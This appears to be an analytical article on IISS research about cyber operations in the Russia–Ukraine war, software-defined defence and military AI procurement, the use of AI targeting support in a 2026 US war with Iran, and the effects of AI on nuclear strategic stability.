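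Black concludes that defence rather than offence has been "the story of Russia's war" in cyberspace. He credits years of Ukrainian investment, new laws, and help from foreign governments and companies. He warns that the help could run out and that Russia's hackers remain highly skilled. His evidence may miss some Russian successes against military targets, because publicly reported attacks are only "the tip of the iceberg" and Ukraine keeps attacks on its armed forces secret.

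The war only partly fits the IISS's 2022 verdict. Russia's leaders were less hesitant than the IISS had described, since they evidently had enough confidence in cyber operations to build them into an invasion plan. The results gave them little reason for that confidence. The programme's 2021 volume was more accurate about capability. Breaking Defense quotes its judgement that Russia "appears not to have given priority" to the precise tools needed for high-intensity war.

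Other governments still use cyber operations in conflicts. In a review of 2025, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counts the India–Pakistan crisis of that May as the first time the two countries had openly made cyber operations part of an armed conflict. Iran and Israel also used cyber operations to retaliate against each other during their confrontation. These cases suggest that states now regard cyber operations as a normal part of fighting, but they don't show whether states expect to gain anything important from them.

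### The Cyber Power Matrix

The ten campaigns were a small sample, and the Cyber Power Matrix is meant to be a much broader record. It sorts state activity by three layers of cyberspace, which Singh called physical, logical and virtual in the interview with Naicker. In such schemes, the physical layer usually means cables and machines, the logical layer means the software and rules that move data between them, and the third layer means the accounts and identities people use.

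Singh's main example from the physical layer was undersea cables, which take about 40 days on average to repair. In February 2023 (Singh mistakenly said 2022), Chinese vessels cut both cables to Taiwan's Matsu Islands within days of each other, leaving the islands without internet. Supplying cables also brings influence, because small Pacific states depend on agreements with larger ones for new connections. As contrasting examples, Singh cited China's dealings with the Solomon Islands and Fiji's decision to turn towards the United States. None of this would count as an offensive cyber operation in the 2022 report, so the Matrix covers much more of how states compete than the report does.

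When the beta version came out, Singh said that much of the analysis was still to come, but named three trends:

- more states are trying to exert influence in cyberspace
- Western states and their allies are reporting more incidents, either voluntarily or because new rules require it
- governments increasingly use public accusations against other states to build alliances

The second and third trends make the first hard to measure. If victims report more and governments accuse more, a database will show more activity even when the amount of hacking stays the same. Recorded operations will also grow fastest for countries that the West is willing to accuse. Adding more entries will not solve this problem, which the 2022 researchers also had with American sources on China.

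It is unclear whether the full version planned for 2025 appeared.

### AI systems that can carry out attacks

People planned and carried out nearly all the operations described so far, but by late 2026 AI systems could do much of this work themselves. The IISS researchers don't discuss that change in these works, though they mention AI in other contexts. The chapter on China describes it as a way to produce propaganda, and Singh told Naicker that competition over AI would draw more attention to who owns data. But the programme's evidence gives some idea of where AI hackers would make a difference.

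AI is most likely to make a difference to the shortage that held Russia back in 2022, when its hackers ran out of networks they could reach and had too little time to find their way around new ones. Software that could explore many networks at once, quickly and cheaply, might have let Russia keep up the pace of the first week. But Ukraine's defenders were experienced and were fighting back. Defenders can also use AI to find their own weaknesses first, which would favour countries that repair them quickly.

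AI would probably have changed less in Taiwan. China already had plenty of false stories in 2020, and more of them might not have won over voters who were watching events in Hong Kong. More persuasive or more personal messages could have had a greater effect, but the IISS chapter contains no evidence on that.

Better tools would not necessarily make leaders more confident either. A leader who orders an attack in a crisis needs to know roughly what it will hit, and an AI system that chooses its own route through a network makes that harder to predict. Human planners already find this difficult. The Viasat attack, which was aimed at Ukraine, also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany.

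## What have IISS researchers said about AI in war?

In June 2018 the IISS held its first special session on AI and cyber warfare at the Shangri-La Dialogue, titled "New Strategic Technologies and the Future of Conflict". Kanuck, then director of the cyber programme, chaired it. The expert speakers wanted governments to act before AI and cyber threats overwhelmed their ability to respond during a crisis, according to Shephard Media's *US needs to become proactive on AI and cyber threats*. Shephard's reporter was the only journalist in the room. Many delegates attended, but a participant writing in *Reflections from the 17th Shangri-La Dialogue*, published by the Centre for Strategic Futures, a Singaporean government think tank, still considered new technology the most obvious gap in the weekend's discussions.

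The programme does not appear to have followed the session with a study of AI in war. Most of what the institute has published on the subject comes from other researchers and from contributors to *Survival*. The journal publishes articles by outsiders, so their arguments are not the institute's position.

Rohozinski, the programme's former consulting fellow, has come closest to connecting the programme's subject with AI. In *Weaponising AI*, an article for *Survival*, Rohozinski and Spirito (2026) argue that AI makes experienced hackers more productive and gives beginners advanced techniques. Defenders have to add AI to decades-old infrastructure, while attackers can build new systems for offence. The article leaves open whether defensive AI can improve fast enough. Rohozinski had left the programme seven years earlier, so this isn't the programme's work either.

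### Software-defined defence

The institute's most substantial work on military AI is *Software-defined Defence* (Soare, Singh and Nouwens, February 2023). The report examines why armed forces find it hard to adopt modern software, particularly AI. Its title page lists the institute but no programme. Its focus on procurement and military capability suggests that it came from the Defence and Military Analysis team rather than the cyber programme.

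*Software-defined defence* means building forces so that what weapons and networks can do is determined by software that is separable from the hardware and often updated. Phones work roughly this way, since owners can get new functions without buying a new phone. Soare and colleagues quote two American authors who hope the Pentagon will one day have a "TankOS", a "FighterOS" and a "ShipOS", each running many machines of one type.

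The simplest of the four reasons behind the idea is that software improves faster than hardware. New code can add a function to a weapon in weeks or months, while a comparable change to the hardware may take a decade. Software performed 8% of the functions of the F-4 fighter in 1960, 45% of the F-16's in 1982 and 80% of the F-22's in 2000.

Data is the next foundation, and sensors now collect far more of it than people can look at. One French military satellite takes over 1,000 high-resolution pictures a day, and analysts can process at most 5% of them. American Predator and Reaper drones recorded 14 hours of video on a mission, and 99% of it went to waste until the Pentagon introduced Project Maven, an AI system for analysing intelligence, in 2017. These figures probably overstate the loss, since many of the unseen pictures must show nothing of interest, but nobody can know which ones without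 some way of sorting them.

Forces also need to pass data to one another, and often they can't. At a NATO demonstration in 2019, German army units had incompatible equipment and sent reconnaissance data over their own unsecured mobile phones. The F-22 and F-35, both American fighters, could not share data with each other. Such problems delayed a US Air Force command network and added $600 million to its cost by the end of 2022, when it had still delivered nothing to its users.

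The third foundation is a design principle that engineers should plan the software from the start and let different hardware plug into it. Soare and colleagues give the example of Aegis, a combat system for American warships. Its 2020 upgrade included common core software meant to overcome the original hardware's limits.

Finally, people still set the aims. Operating one Reaper drone takes more than 100 staff, and Soare and colleagues want one person to be able to direct several machines. They insist that this does not take the human "out of the loop", yet they also describe automated processes that remove the need for manual control of individual weapons. A person who sets the goal for a dozen drones has looser control than one who aims each of them, and the report doesn't fully resolve how loose that control may become.

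### Why hardware-based procurement slows AI

Defence ministries mostly buy software by the "waterfall" method, in which engineers finish one stage, such as the design, before starting the next. This works well for a ship's hull, which is expensive to change once built, but poorly for AI, because developers have to retrain a model when the enemy changes its vehicles or camouflage. Software companies instead use "agile" methods, in which they release small changes, watch how people use them and revise.

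The bigger obstacle is that contractors usually write military software for one particular piece of hardware. Updating the software may then require changing the hardware too, and only the original maker may have the right or the knowledge to do that. The sole supplier for the computers on three American naval aircraft delivered three software releases in ten years. Forces that buy such systems often have to wait for the mid-life upgrade, 10 to 15 years after the weapon enters service.

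Neither defence budget managers nor contractors have a strong reason to change how military software is developed. Software makes up only 1–2% of the cost of a major aircraft, ship or helicopter programme, so budget managers give it little attention. Contractors earn money from long upgrades. Soare and colleagues add that political and military leaders dislike letting soldiers help decide what a system should do, which agile development requires.

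By 2021–22 more than half of the Pentagon's unclassified major programmes used some form of faster development. But fewer than one in three of those delivered new functions less than six months apart, and fewer than one in ten released software every two to four weeks, the pace a Pentagon advisory board had recommended. Technology companies typically release software every two weeks to three months.

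That comparison is a little unfair to the ministries, because a faulty update to a missile battery may kill its users rather than just annoy them, as a faulty shopping app would. Soare and colleagues accept that payroll software and fire-control software need different treatment and that AI is still "brittle". The hard part is testing dangerous software quickly, and ministries can't solve that just by copying the companies.

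### The five countries

The report compares China, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its spending figures come closest to measuring the gaps between these countries. The last column below shows the AI figure divided by the total.

| Country | Defence spending, 2022 ($bn) | Pledged defence research on AI, per year ($bn) | AI as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 766.6 | 0.8–2.5 | 0.1–0.3% |
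| China | 242.4 | 0.3–1.6 | 0.1–0.7% |
| United Kingdom | 71.4 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.6–0.7% |
| France | 54.4 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Germany | 53.4 | 0.2 | 0.4% |

Soare and colleagues conclude that a transatlantic gap has opened in both capability and doctrine. The three European countries together pledged between about a third as much money as the United States and about the same amount, depending on which American estimate is used. Britain and Germany pledged a larger share of their defence spending than the United States did. The gap therefore comes largely from the size of the American budget, and a European government could not close it simply by taking AI more seriously.

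The figures are rough. They are pledges, and Soare and colleagues could not find out how much governments actually spent. The Chinese estimate uses data from 2020. Outside estimates of American spending reach $50 billion, but that figure includes autonomy and probably a lot of hardware.

The United States at least had a plan, although its army, navy and air force were each developing a separate command network. China can direct private technology companies to help its armed forces, but poor coordination between local and central authorities wastes some of that advantage. China's unclassified AI contracts in 2020 averaged only about $251,000.

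France protects its own suppliers. When In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for American intelligence, showed interest in the French AI company Preligens in 2020, French funds helped raise over €20 million to keep the company in French ownership. France's defence innovation agency had 454 projects under way, but there was no public evidence that any had reached the armed forces. Britain had started to experiment with faster development, but almost half of its defence ministry's annual digital spending went on upgrading or replacing three core office systems. Germany still relied mostly on the waterfall method. Its Cyber Innovation Hub had built travel and health apps for soldiers within six months, but German certification rules would probably prevent a combat application from being ready that quickly.

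IISS's *Digitalisation of Defence in NATO and the EU* (August 2023) describes digitalisation as "not especially glamorous" but necessary before armed forces can have target-identification algorithms, autonomous systems or software-defined defence. The German soldiers with their mobile phones illustrate why, since an AI system that recommends targets is little use to a brigade whose units can't send each other a map.

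### The claims after the war with Iran

The 2023 report mentions Project Maven as a way to sort drone footage. Maven has since become a *decision-support system*, software that sorts data or proposes options or targets to a commander who makes the decision. The Pentagon relied on it, under its new name, the Maven Smart System, in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior American officials acknowledged that the system identified priority targets and helped choose weapons for them.

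The armed forces supply satellite images and information on munitions and troops. Software from the data company Palantir combines these and passes them through several analytical systems, including Claude, a commercial AI model made by Anthropic. Claude helps interpret the material and produce target recommendations that officers can easily use, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *AI and the US-Israel-Iran War*. Amazon provides the cloud computing. Soare and colleagues had something close to this in mind, with private companies supplying the software and existing aircraft and missiles connecting to it.

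The Americans reportedly hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls that pace impossible for people working alone. But air forces prepare target lists long before a war, so the number of strikes doesn't show how many targets the software found. The war still supports the IISS's claim of a transatlantic gap, since no European force has publicly shown anything similar on this scale.

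European governments have responded in two ways. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, which gives its European members much of the same technology and narrows the gap in capability, but leaves them dependent on an American supplier. Many governments also want AI of their own. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure…* (Bego, 2026) lists the pursuit of "sovereign AI" and a boom in defence technology among the trends that could produce a race with more competitors. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that Britain's new government has "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI. Soare and colleagues wrote that Europeans could still bridge the gap if they chose to. By late 2026 Europeans had plainly made that choice, but how much of the money produces working systems will depend on procurement.

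The claim that China is narrowing the West's lead is harder to test, because China has not fought a war with these systems. Andreas Urbanski, who has worked at Google and Airbus, goes further than the IISS did in a guest article for RUSI, *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*. He thinks China already leads in combining AI with robotics and mass-producing the result. If he is right, the 2023 report put too much weight on software, since a country with a million drones might beat one that has slightly better code but only a thousand drones. But parades and factory output are weak evidence of how well machines will work together under attack, and the war in Iran is evidence that American forces can use AI in combat.

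### Who makes the decision?

Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) concludes that AI-supported targeting is becoming normal. It quotes the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, who said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

Cooper's assurance covers who gives the order, but not whether that person has enough time and information to refuse. If a system produces recommendations faster than officers can check them, their approval may become a formality, even with a human still in the process.

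In the August–September 2025 issue of *Survival*, Anna Gielas argues that the interfaces of autonomous weapons must keep people actively engaged so that they stay mentally ready to intervene, according to the publisher's description. A person who only watches a screen may lose track of events and be unable to take over when something goes wrong. Anwar Mhajne, writing about Gaza and the regulation of military AI in the April–May 2026 issue, is more concerned with bias. According to the publisher's description, she argues that AI can make human prejudices look neutral and push moral judgement aside.

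Gielas's remedy is practical, but keeping people engaged takes time, and commanders buy these systems to save time. Mhajne's worry applies even to an attentive officer, because someone who believes a recommendation is objective has less reason to question it. Defenders of decision-support systems can reply that people choosing targets without software also make terrible mistakes, sometimes because they overlooked information a machine would have found.

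The war in Iran showed how deadly such mistakes can be. On 28 February a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them students. Klare's article cites a New York Times report that an ongoing American investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not establish whether Maven recommended the target, and an outdated map or a human error could have had the same result.

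### AI and strategic stability

The IISS cyber programme appears to have published no dedicated study of how AI affects strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. Saltini (2023) writes in *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* that British researchers in general had so far written little on the question. Saltini's list of British institutions working on it includes King's College London and Chatham House but not the IISS.

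Mark Fitzpatrick, who had led the institute's work on nuclear non-proliferation, published an article on AI and nuclear command in *Survival* in 2019. Saltini counts it among the works that identify risks. In the April–May 2026 issue, Nathan Orlando's "Salvific User Error" examines how human judgement has helped to prevent the use of nuclear weapons. The title suggests that an operator who departs from the procedure may save everyone.

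The best-known case is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov thought a real attack would involve many more, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. An AI system trained to follow the procedure might have passed the warning on.

SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper from June 2025, shows what a dedicated study examines. It concerns AI outside nuclear weapon systems, which can still affect a nuclear crisis in three ways:

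- Faster operations leave leaders less time, so they are more likely to miscalculate.
- A system that gives advice without clear reasons can bias a leader towards acting.
- Autonomous weapons may threaten a state's second-strike forces, the weapons it would use to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

The last of these could do damage even if the weapons never worked. Suppose one state builds drones to track another's missile submarines. If the second state believes the drones are effective, it may fear losing its submarines and feel pressure to use its missiles early in a crisis.

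Misread signals and attacks on command networks add to the danger. A system trained mostly on peacetime data could mistake an unusual exercise for preparations to attack. An intruder in a warning network could feed it false data or cut it off, and a government that lost contact with its forces might assume that an attack had begun. Britain's defence ministry insists on human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. This guards against a machine launching them, but a leader could still act on a false warning.

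There is also a good case that AI could make crises safer. Saltini reports that experts think it could either increase or reduce decision time and awareness. Software that analyses images in minutes gives a leader more time to think, as long as nobody uses the time saved to strike sooner. AI could also help inspectors check that states are keeping arms-control agreements. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* puts most weight on another benefit, that AI may help people think through escalation and bargaining when they are very uncertain.

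Petrov's case supports this side too. The machine raised the alarm because it mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles, and a better machine might not have done so. But Petrov could doubt the alarm partly because an attack with only five missiles made no sense and he knew the system was new. A more reliable system would give fewer false alarms, but officers would be more inclined to believe the ones that remained. The net effect depends on how rare the errors become and how much officers' trust grows, and there is very little evidence on either.

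AI has become much more prominent at the institute's meetings since Kanuck's session. At a recent Shangri-La Dialogue, apparently in 2026, a panel on strategic stability spent most of its time on AI, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat at Asia's premier defense summit*. The governments attending made no new agreements on military AI.
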